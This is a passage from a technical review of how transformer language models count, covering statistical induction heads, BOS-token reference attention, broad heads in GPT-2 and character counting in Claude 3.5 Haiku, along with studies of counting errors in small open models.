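| 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, note this mismatch in their own construction and report that the linear approximation can come close to the best possible loss, but their vocabularies had only two or three types. With 50,000 types, s must be about 22 to give a probability of 50% to a token that makes up half of a text, if all the others are rare. If another token makes up a quarter of the same text, it gets about 0.2% with the same s.

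An MLP after the head can compute the logarithm. It doesn't need the length N, because ln(c/N) = ln c − ln N, and ln N is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax. The BOS token is still useful as a prior, since it keeps the logarithm finite for tokens that have not occurred.

In a full-size model, a copying head adds to logits that already reflect what the model learned in training. If the head adds s·f to the logit of a token with in-context frequency f, it multiplies the ratio of that token's probability to the probability of a token absent from the text by exp(s·f). With s = 10, the head multiplies this ratio by about 2.7 for a token that makes up a tenth of the text.

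### Statistical induction heads

In natural text, the next token depends on the order of the previous tokens as well as their frequencies. Edelman and colleagues studied the simplest case, a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one through a table of transition probabilities. They drew a new random table for every training sequence, so the network had to estimate it from the input. The best estimate uses counts of token pairs. With k token types, the estimated probability that j follows i is (c_ij + 1)/(N_i + k), where N_i is the number of times i has occurred before and c_ij is the number of those times that j came next.

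Two attention layers can compute the observed pair frequencies. In the first, each position copies the token before it. In the second, the last position attends evenly to all positions whose previous token equals the current token, and averages the tokens there. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. It again attends uniformly to matching tokens, but it matches on the previous token and outputs the proportions of the tokens that came next. In "a a b a", the last position attends to the second a and the b, so a and b each get a proportion of 1/2.

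The two-layer, attention-only networks learned this solution in stages. They first predicted all tokens with equal probability. They quickly moved to predictions close to the in-context frequencies of single tokens, stayed there for a long time, and then quickly changed to pair frequencies. By the end of training, their loss was near the Bayesian optimum and their attention patterns matched the construction. One-layer networks never moved on to pair frequencies.

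The single-token solution seems to delay learning of the better solution, which uses pair statistics. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that single-token frequencies carried no information, the networks learned pair statistics much faster, even when tested on the original data. An analysis of a simplified network without a softmax suggests a reason. At the start of training, the first layer gets no useful signal about which position to copy, and it favours the current one. The second layer still attends evenly to all positions, so together the two layers implement exactly the single-token solution. The second layer has to become selective before the first layer learns to copy the previous token.

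Longer patterns produced more stages. When each token depended on the previous two, networks with three heads per layer, trained on 200-token sequences, passed through uniform, single-token, pair and triple statistics. Networks with one head did no better than pair statistics. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers an explanation for the plateaus. It constructs weights that compute the statistics of shorter patterns and finds that they are near-stationary points, where the gradient is almost zero and training is slow.

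*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited training data and don't explore how the network performs when the prior changes. The first objection matters because a network that sees a new chain in every sequence has nothing to memorize. The second is too strong, because the experiment with altered training data did test networks on a distribution other than the one they were trained on.

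*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) extends the construction, proving that a two-layer network with one second-layer head per token type can output the conditional frequencies for all types at once. A Bayesian learner needs these frequencies to judge whether a simpler or a more complex chain explains the input better.

D'Angelo and colleagues add the prior. In their construction, the BOS token has a score κ, and an earlier position scores higher the more of its preceding tokens match the current context. If the BOS token's score exceeds that of an exact match by ln(αm), and all other positions get negligible weight, the output is the pair formula with α added to every count. For their experiments, with five token types and α = 1, the required difference is 1.61.

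Without a BOS token, partial matches can smooth the estimate instead. If the score advantage of a match is moderate, positions that match only some of the context also get weight, and they move the estimate toward the frequencies of shorter patterns. The required advantage depends on the input's length, whereas the BOS token's advantage over an exact match can stay the same at every length. According to an approximate formula, with five token types and a context of two tokens, each matching token should add about 2.0 to the score for an input of 64 tokens and about 4.4 for one of 1,000.

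D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers for a million steps. On chains whose transition rows were independent of one another, networks without a BOS token spread their attention over partial matches, while networks with one attended to exact matches and the BOS token. Both came close to the Bayesian optimum. When contexts that shared their most recent token also had similar transitions, the networks used partial matches even with a BOS token, and they beat every version that added a fixed constant to the counts. The experiments show that training finds a good weight for the prior, but they don't test whether it can find the prior itself, because D'Angelo and colleagues fixed the BOS embedding to the uniform vector their construction requires.

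Feder and Urbanke measured how much using token order improves prediction. Their chains over 64 symbols have a depth L that controls how strongly the next token depends on the current one. At L = 0 the tokens are independent, and using their order helped neither the ideal predictor nor the transformer. At L = 3, after 64 tokens, the gain from using order was 0.262 bits for the ideal predictor and 0.263 bits for the transformer.

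### Competition with memorized sources

When the training data contain a limited number of chains, a network can instead recognize which chain produced the input and recall its table. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on 512-token sequences from 4 to 2,048 fixed ten-state chains. They describe four algorithms.

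| | Single-token frequencies | Pair frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the input alone | Predict the in-context frequencies | Predict the observed transitions |
| Retrieve a training chain | Recognize the chain by its frequencies | Recognize the chain by its transitions |

To distinguish the four algorithms, Park and colleagues shuffled the input and measured how much the networks' predictions changed. Shuffling preserves single-token frequencies but destroys pair statistics. They also checked whether the predictions for a new chain were closer to the training chains than to other random chains. A weighted mixture of the four algorithms fitted the networks' predictions almost perfectly.

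Which algorithm dominated depended on the number of training chains and the length of training, as well as on the architecture. With 128 chains, performance on new chains improved sharply after about 600 steps, then slowly worsened as retrieval, which predicts the training chains better, replaced estimation. Quadrupling the embedding dimension to 256 raised the number of chains needed for pair estimation 16-fold, to 1,024. With two states instead of ten, even 2,048 chains almost never led to pair estimation.

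Different internal computations could produce the behaviour that the mixture describes. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internal connections of similar networks, with ten states, 64 dimensions and sequences of up to 256 tokens. For each connection between two components, they replaced the signal with its average over many inputs and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections that mattered.

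In the stage that relies on single-token frequencies, the first attention layer averages almost uniformly over the sequence, and the first MLP turns this average directly into logits. The current token has almost no effect. This is the clearest case where interventions, as well as attention patterns, support the frequency mechanism. Networks restricted to the traced circuits, with small changes, kept much of their performance.

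Some networks use the same average to recognize a chain by its frequencies. The first layer computes the average with near-uniform attention, and the MLPs combine it with the current token to recall a stored transition table. Near-uniform attention alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a network predicts the frequencies or uses them to identify the source of the sequence.

Gibson and colleagues also find two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower one, the network memorizes the chains before it can learn pair estimation. Between the two, it learns pair estimation but later abandons it, after a time that scales roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the upper threshold. Above the upper threshold, the network seems unable to store the chains reliably, and it keeps estimating from the input.

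### Predicting the tokens that are absent

Dividing by the length makes each occurrence of a token have less influence as the input grows. This is right for estimating frequency, because one occurrence among two tokens is better evidence that a token is common than one among twenty. Dividing is a mistake when a single occurrence should determine the prediction at any length, as in board games where a player can't use an occupied square.

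*Learning What's Missing* (Zsámboki, Levi et al., 2025) studies this case with the set complement task. The input is s distinct tokens from a vocabulary of v, and the network has to give equal probability to the v − s missing tokens. A single uniform head can do this with a copying map of the opposite sign, so that each input token lowers its own logit. Since the head averages, it lowers each of these logits by an amount proportional to 1/s.

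They define precision as the smallest gap between the logit of a missing token and that of a token in the input. For a one-layer network with constant attention, no MLP and no BOS token, they prove that a precision of C on inputs of one and two tokens, with a gap of at most 2C for single tokens, guarantees a precision of 2C/s on longer inputs of s tokens. The network therefore always ranks missing tokens first, but the guaranteed margin shrinks as the input gets longer.

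With v = 33 and C = 10, tokens already in the input get at most about 0.0003% of the probability when s is 2. When s is 20, the guaranteed gap is only 1, so they can get up to 36%. The hand-built network in the paper avoids this by making each token's effect v times as large, so the gap never falls below C. The theorem also shows that the task needs at least v − 1 embedding dimensions.

To look for remedies, Zsámboki and colleagues trained 260,000 small networks with vocabularies of 3 to 33 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to v − 1 tokens. They expected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to make the surviving parts learn larger logit changes. Among networks with spare dimensions and a large difference between training and test lengths, the best ones often had more dropout. This correlation across randomly chosen settings doesn't show whether dropout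 increased the logit changes. Averaging the weights over training steps improved the results more reliably.

The highest-ranked token was almost always missing from the input, and in the best networks it was present less than 0.05% of the time. Most of the remaining error was therefore in the probabilities rather than the top choice, as the theorem predicts. Weight averaging also helped a larger transformer predict legal moves in the board game Othello after training on only the first 15 to 59 moves of each game, while dropout made no significant difference. The Othello result tests the training method, since legal moves depend on much more than which squares are free.

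### Broad attention in GPT-2

Interpretability researchers have found heads in GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model that OpenAI released in 2019, whose attention is broad and depends little on content. In the first layer, they split each attention weight into two factors:

a_i = pos_i·f(x_i) / Σ_j pos_j·f(x_j)

For a fixed current token, the factor pos_i depends only on the position i, and f(x_i) depends only on the token at that position. The positional factors are the attention weights the head would have if all tokens were identical.

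Six of the twelve first-layer heads have nearly the same positional pattern, which falls off exponentially over about 50 tokens. Two others have nearly uniform patterns. One of these two attends almost entirely to copies of the current token, and almost evenly across the text, as relation-based counting requires.

For the six broad heads, the denominator barely changes between similar texts. If a head spreads its weight evenly over n tokens, the variance of the denominator is the variance of f divided by n, because differences between tokens average out. If we treat the denominator as a constant, the output is a sum in which each recent token contributes a fixed vector, with a weight that depends on its distance. Together, the six heads therefore give the first MLP a record of which tokens occurred recently and how often, but almost no information about their order. The approximation is less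 accurate for two of the six heads, one of which attends more to keywords and the other to common words such as "the". The researchers expect errors of up to about 25% for these two.

They used this approximation to find MLP neurons that respond to the kind of text, mostly by reading the weights instead of running the model. About 100 of the 3,072 first-layer neurons get a large contribution from at least one token, and most of those have top tokens that share a topic, language or tone. One neuron gets positive contributions from British spellings and negative ones from American spellings. Another gets about +1 from tokens containing an opening bracket and −1 from those containing a closing one, so it receives a fading version of the running bracket balance. For a neuron that responds to religious texts, the predicted activations had errors of about ±0.5 and usually showed correctly whether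 the neuron was active.

Like the retrieving networks of Gibson and colleagues, these neurons use frequencies to classify the text instead of copying them into the prediction. For this purpose, twenty British spellings are stronger evidence than two, even if the proportions are equal, but an average gives only the proportion. Averaging over only the last 50 or so tokens largely avoids this problem, because the number of tokens averaged is nearly constant once the text is long enough.

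GPT-2's first token matters early in a text, when there is less evidence. Each input starts with an end-of-text token, which serves as a BOS token. This token has a large content factor, so it takes much of the attention weight and weakens the broad heads' other contributions for about the first 50 tokens. A large λ would have the same effect. The neurons therefore respond less strongly to the evidence in short texts, though this doesn't show that training favoured the arrangement for that reason.

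Broad heads also occur in later layers. The second layer has many whose attention depends almost only on position. The researchers estimated the positional factors there by averaging each head's keys over about 500 texts. This estimate is less exact because later layers mix position with content. Some later heads put most of their weight on the initial token when they have little to contribute.

The evidence for how the six first-layer heads affect the neurons is strong, because the weights alone predict much of what the neurons do. The analysis has no comparable test of how the neurons affect predictions. In small networks, Gibson and colleagues removed the broad heads or replaced their outputs and measured the change in next-token probabilities, but the analysis doesn't include this experiment. It is therefore unclear whether the heads make GPT-2 more likely to repeat a word that is frequent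 in the text or only help it identify the kind of text.

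## Do pretrained language models count this way?

The GPT-2 head that attends almost evenly to copies of the current token has the attention pattern that counting requires, but this doesn't show that later layers turn the pattern into a number. A pretrained model's accuracy at counting doesn't show how it counts either, because a model can hold an accurate count internally and still give the wrong answer, or answer correctly by a method unlike any of the hand-built constructions.

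### Direct answers, written-out counting and code

Yehudai and colleagues gave language models an array and its length, and asked how often one of its entries occurred. They asked for just one number, so that the models had to count without writing anything down. The four models were Phi 3.5 Mini, Qwen 2.5 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, all from 2024 and with two to four billion parameters. The arrays had 5 to 30 entries with 2, 4 or 8 possible values, and each model received ten arrays for each combination of length and number of possible values.

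Gemma's and Llama's errors grew steeply with array length. Qwen and Phi made much smaller errors, which also grew with length, and grew faster when the arrays had more possible values. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the smaller errors to Qwen's training on code and mathematics and Phi's training on synthetic logic data. This is plausible, but the four models differ in many other ways.

The paper also concludes that the rising error is inherent in the architecture, but these tests can't show that. Absolute error grows with length even for a model that doesn't count. On random arrays with two possible values, always answering half the length gives an average error of 0.9 for 5 entries and 2.2 for 30. The tests also don't bear on the paper's argument about crowded embeddings, because an array has at most eight different values while each model has more than 2,000 embedding dimensions. Since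 the prompt states the length, a model could also get the count by multiplying a proportion by that length, without using a reference token.

Yehudai and colleagues leave models with more than 100 billion parameters to future work, so their results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

A model that writes out its count as it goes through the array only has to find the next entry and, if it matches, add one to the last number it wrote. It doesn't have to recover a large count from a small attention weight, but it does have to keep its place. Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested this way, still got worse as the arrays grew. For an array of 20 entries that contained six 2s, it listed an extra 2 and answered seven. On longer arrays it often wrote a Python program instead and then made up the program's output, because it had no way to run code. Running a counting program gives an exact count,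 as long as the model copies the array into it correctly.

Small models can also fail because of formatting. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families lists of ten words and asked for a single number. The table shows their answers, with the correct answer in the column heading.

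| Model | Ten "apple", spaces (10) | Ten "apple", commas (10) | Nine "apple", one "banana", spaces (9) | Ten different words, spaces (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Putting commas between the words corrected two models' counts, although the number of words stayed the same. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 for every repeated word or letter that Venkatesh tried, but it counted ten 1s and ten 0s correctly. Each word in the lists is a single token, so the errors can't come from the way the tokenizer splits words. The evidence is thin because each result comes from one prompt. Venkatesh ran each prompt with ten random seeds, but the repeats add no evidence because the models always chose the most probable token. The models also date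 from 2024, and the largest has seven billion parameters.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give much more detail about mechanism in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer Anthropic, predicts line breaks. Many texts, such as emails and source code, have lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model needs the number of characters since the last line break, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

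This task differs from counting matching tokens because every token since the last line break contributes, and each should contribute its length in characters instead of 1. Suppose a head averages over the newline token and all tokens since. If the newline's value is 0 and every other token's value is its length, the output grows with the number of characters.

An appendix to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a later version of the paper, describes a toy head of this kind. The head starts with all its attention on the newline. Each later token takes a fixed share α, so after j tokens the newline keeps 1 − αj. With α = 0.05 and tokens of 4, 7 and 1 characters, the output is 0.05·(4 + 7 + 1) = 0.6. The output is proportional to the number of characters, so no later layer has to invert a fraction. But the head only works for lines of up to 1/α tokens, or 20 in this example.

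The newline serves as a reference token here, but it differs from a BOS token with a fixed score. A fixed score would give the newline a weight of λ/(λ + j) after j tokens. For λ = 20, this is 0.91 after two tokens, close to the toy head's 0.90, but 0.67 after ten tokens, where the toy head has 0.50. To follow the straight line exactly, the newline's weight relative to one other token has to shrink from 20 to 20 − j as the line grows, so its score has to depend on position.

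The scores of the real heads must depend on position even more strongly. Gurnee and colleagues found that each of the important first-layer heads attends only to the newline for some number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens and no longer attends to it at all once the line is about eight tokens long. With fixed scores, a newline that had 95% of the weight after four tokens would still have 90% after eight.

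The head's output combines a guess based on its attention with a correction for token length:

- While the head attends to the newline, the line can only be a few tokens long, so the output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters.
- Once the head has left the newline, the output favours about 40 characters, since eight tokens of five characters make 40.
- If the tokens it attends to are short, the output shifts toward lower counts, and if they are long, toward higher ones.
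- When the attention is split between the newline and other tokens, the output is a mixture of these.

Each head therefore distinguishes lengths only in a limited range. Other heads shift their attention away from the newline at different points, and the sum of their outputs covers the whole range. Gurnee and colleagues measured how well these sums predict the character count, using R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean. Five first-layer heads reached 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. The second-layer heads work in a similar way but also use the first layer's estimate.

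Heads with different λ could divide up the range of counts in the same way. However, according to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, attention heads in Haiku affect the character count four times as much as MLPs do, whereas in CountAttend and Tracr an MLP turns the attention weight into a count.

Most of the heads also depart from uniform attention by giving longer tokens more weight. This would distort a count of tokens but can help when counting characters. Haiku therefore uses a reference token, but the attention around it is uneven, and Haiku relies on several rough estimates instead of one exact inversion.

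Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream separately for each resulting count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve rather than along a single direction. Six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. They argue that storing the count along a single direction would require either very long vectors or very small steps between neighbouring counts. The curve keeps the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts apart. The estimate is still noisy, and classifiers trained to read the count after the second layer have a typical error of five characters.

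### Testing the account by intervention

Probes only show that information is present, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the character count by removing the dimensions that hold it from one early layer. Loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere, while removing random dimensions had little effect. They also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the count with the average vectors for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they replaced only the six-dimensional part.

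These two experiments are strong evidence that the model uses the count, but they don't test how the heads compute it. Another experiment comes closer to testing this. In files that record changes to code, the characters "@@" mark a place where a line count might restart, and some counting heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@". When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line length, these heads attended to it there too, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

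If the newline acts as a reference, a second token that draws attention away from it should distort the estimate, as it did here. Most of the 180 other character pairs that Gurnee and colleagues inserted had only moderate effects. The most disruptive pairs were mainly code symbols, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the newline tended to lower the probability of a line break more. Changing only the attention weights would have been a more conclusive test, because inserted characters could affect the prediction in other ways.

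Later in the model, each newline also stores the width of the line it ends, and certain heads compare this width with the current character count. They attend most strongly to the newline when the count is slightly below the width, so a large weight on the newline means that few characters remain, whereas in the first layer it means that few tokens have passed. A high weight on a token is therefore not enough to tell what a head is measuring.

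All this evidence comes from one model and from a task common in its training data. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal reproduction on open models, finds that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### Letters inside tokens

Counting letters is harder to set up than counting words because tokens are often whole words or parts of words, so the letters a question asks about may never appear as separate tokens. A uniform head can still count them if each token's value holds the number of times the letter occurs in it. Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The values for the letter r are 1, 0 and 2. A head that gives the BOS token λ times the weight of each piece outputs 3/(λ + 3) for the letter and λ/(λ + 3) for the BOS token. Their ratio is 3/λ, which gives the count because λ is fixed. The averaging works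 as before, so the harder requirement is that each token's embedding encodes its spelling.

Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku's embeddings encode a token's length as its position on a small loop, so the model can obtain the number of characters without reading them one by one. This doesn't show that the embeddings also encode which letters a token contains.

Tokenization doesn't seem to be the main problem. Venkatesh reports that Zhang, Cao and You showed in a 2024 paper that it explains only a fraction of counting errors. Venkatesh also reports that *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting in Llama and Qwen models, finds that the models encode the correct count in early layers and suppress it in later ones.

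### Repeated words: a count that doesn't reach the answer

Venkatesh describes the same mismatch between a model's internal count and its answer when the input is a list of repeated words. Venkatesh fitted a linear regression to predict the number of words from the vector at the last token of prompts with 3 to 15 repeated words. In Llama 3.2 1B, the regression's R² was above 0.99 from the first layer on, although the model answered 8 for a list of ten. In each of the three models that miscounted, an MLP at 85% to 93% of the network's depth makes a fixed wrong number the most likely answer.

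In Llama 3.2 1B, setting this MLP's output to zero left the answer at 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words and changed it to 16 for lists of 12 and 15. In Llama 3.2 3B, Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with its average over prompts with different words. The answers became 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 words. Three of these are right and the others are off by one, so the larger model had a good estimate that the MLP normally hides. The claim that one MLP causes the failure is weaker for the smaller model, since removing it never produced the correct answer.

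The probes may also have detected the prompt's length rather than a count of "apple". Each additional "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, so a direction that encodes length would predict the number of words just as well. A uniform causal head with a BOS token can supply this length even if no head compares the words with "apple".

The lists with a banana distinguish the number of words from the number of apples, since they contain ten words but only nine apples. All five models got them wrong. Qwen2.5 3B answered 10, the number of words, but it doesn't always give the length: it answered 0 for a list of ten bananas and 1 for a list with a single apple. Probes trained on lists of the same length but with different numbers of apples would show whether the models encode the number of matches.

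The attention measurements don't settle this either. Venkatesh measured how widely attention was spread over the words, averaged across all layers, and found nearly the same value for ten apples as for nine apples and a banana. This rules out a collapse of attention onto a few words as the cause of the errors. But an average over the whole network can't show whether any single head weights the apples equally and the banana less.

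Failures on long lists may have another cause. Barbero and colleagues measured near-identical last-layer vectors in Gemma 7B for strings of about 50 ones. The decodable counts in Venkatesh's models go up to 15, so both results can be true. A short list may leave a clear count that a later layer overrides, while a long list may leave differences between counts that are too small for any later layer to use. Gemma 7B also dates from 2024, and the measurement doesn't cover current models.

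### Evidence for other methods

Other studies cover only parts of the process. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) finds heads in the middle layers of Llama-70B that attend from the last token to the items in a list that satisfy a condition, such as belonging to a category. Uniform counting needs this selection step, but to produce a count, such a head would also have to weight the selected items about equally and share its attention with a reference token. Many tasks besides counting use selection, so these heads are not evidence that the model counts this way.

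According to Venkatesh, an analysis of attention by Hasani and colleagues (2026) shows that a transformer's depth limits how far it can count. This suggests a different method, because a uniform head averages over any number of matches in one layer, so depth shouldn't matter much for it. Depth would matter if the model kept a tally, with each layer passing a partial count from one item to the next or combining the counts of neighbouring groups.

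Length instructions may involve another mechanism. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studies how a model ends a sentence at a requested length. Three heads in layer 18 read from the token that names the unit of length, and their combined output is largest just before the target. They resemble the Haiku heads that compare the character count with the line width, because both respond to the distance from a limit. The layer 18 heads use a running count, but their behaviour doesn't show how the model obtains it.

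*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a model on pictures with up to 49 stones, which it counts perfectly. Replacing the vectors of three black stones with background vectors always lowered the answer by exactly three. The answer therefore depends on those vectors, as it would with a tally or with uniform attention and a reference token. A head that computed only the proportion of black stones would need another source for the total.

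*Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that vision-language models can count small numbers exactly but only estimate larger ones. The formula λ/(λ + c) also predicts growing errors for counts far above λ. But many noisy methods get worse with larger numbers, and Haiku's character estimates become coarser toward the end of a line even though they don't rely on this formula. The error pattern is therefore weak evidence for any one mechanism.

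### What attention to the BOS token means

The obvious sign of uniform counting with a reference token would be heads that put a lot of weight on BOS, and pretrained models very often have such heads. In the five models Venkatesh tested, BOS was the most-attended token at every layer, whether the listed words were the same or different and whether or not the model answered correctly.

This frequency is a reason for doubt, because few heads are likely to be counting. An attention sink is a token that takes a large share of attention regardless of its content. Barbero et al. proposed in *Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?* (2025) that such sinks limit how much tokens mix. Over many layers, repeated averaging can make the vectors at different positions too similar. If the BOS token has a small value vector, a head that puts most of its weight there adds almost nothing, so the vectors stay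 distinct.

The two explanations are compatible. If a head gives BOS a weight of λ/(λ + c) and the BOS token's value is zero, the head adds c/(λ + c) times the value of the matching tokens, so the size of its output depends on c. Later layers may therefore be able to compute the count from this output even if the head attends to BOS only to limit mixing, but whether they do so is disputed.

A test should therefore begin by varying the number of matching words while keeping the list length constant. A counting head's BOS weight should follow λ/(λ + c), and it should stay the same when the list gets longer but the number of matches stays fixed. Meeting these conditions isn't enough to show that the model counts this way, because the softmax makes the BOS weight fall with c in any head that attends to matches, even if no later layer uses the result.

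The decisive test is to change only the BOS token's attention score. Raising it by ln 2 doubles λ. If λ starts at 10, the BOS weight at c = 10 rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If later layers still decode the count with the old λ, their estimate halves, so a model that would have answered 10 should answer about 5. Lowering the score by ln 2 should double the estimate. If attention to BOS only limits mixing, raising the score still weakens what the head adds, but there is no reason for the answer to halve.

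The change has to cover every head whose BOS weight tracks the count, because any head left out could still supply the original count. It should also leave predictions on ordinary text nearly unchanged, as removing the character count did in Haiku. If the model got worse at everything, the heads would more likely be limiting mixing, and a wrong count would be one of many errors. The "@@" experiment in Haiku is the closest to this test, since it gave the heads a second token to attend to, but it included no prediction of how far the estimate should move.
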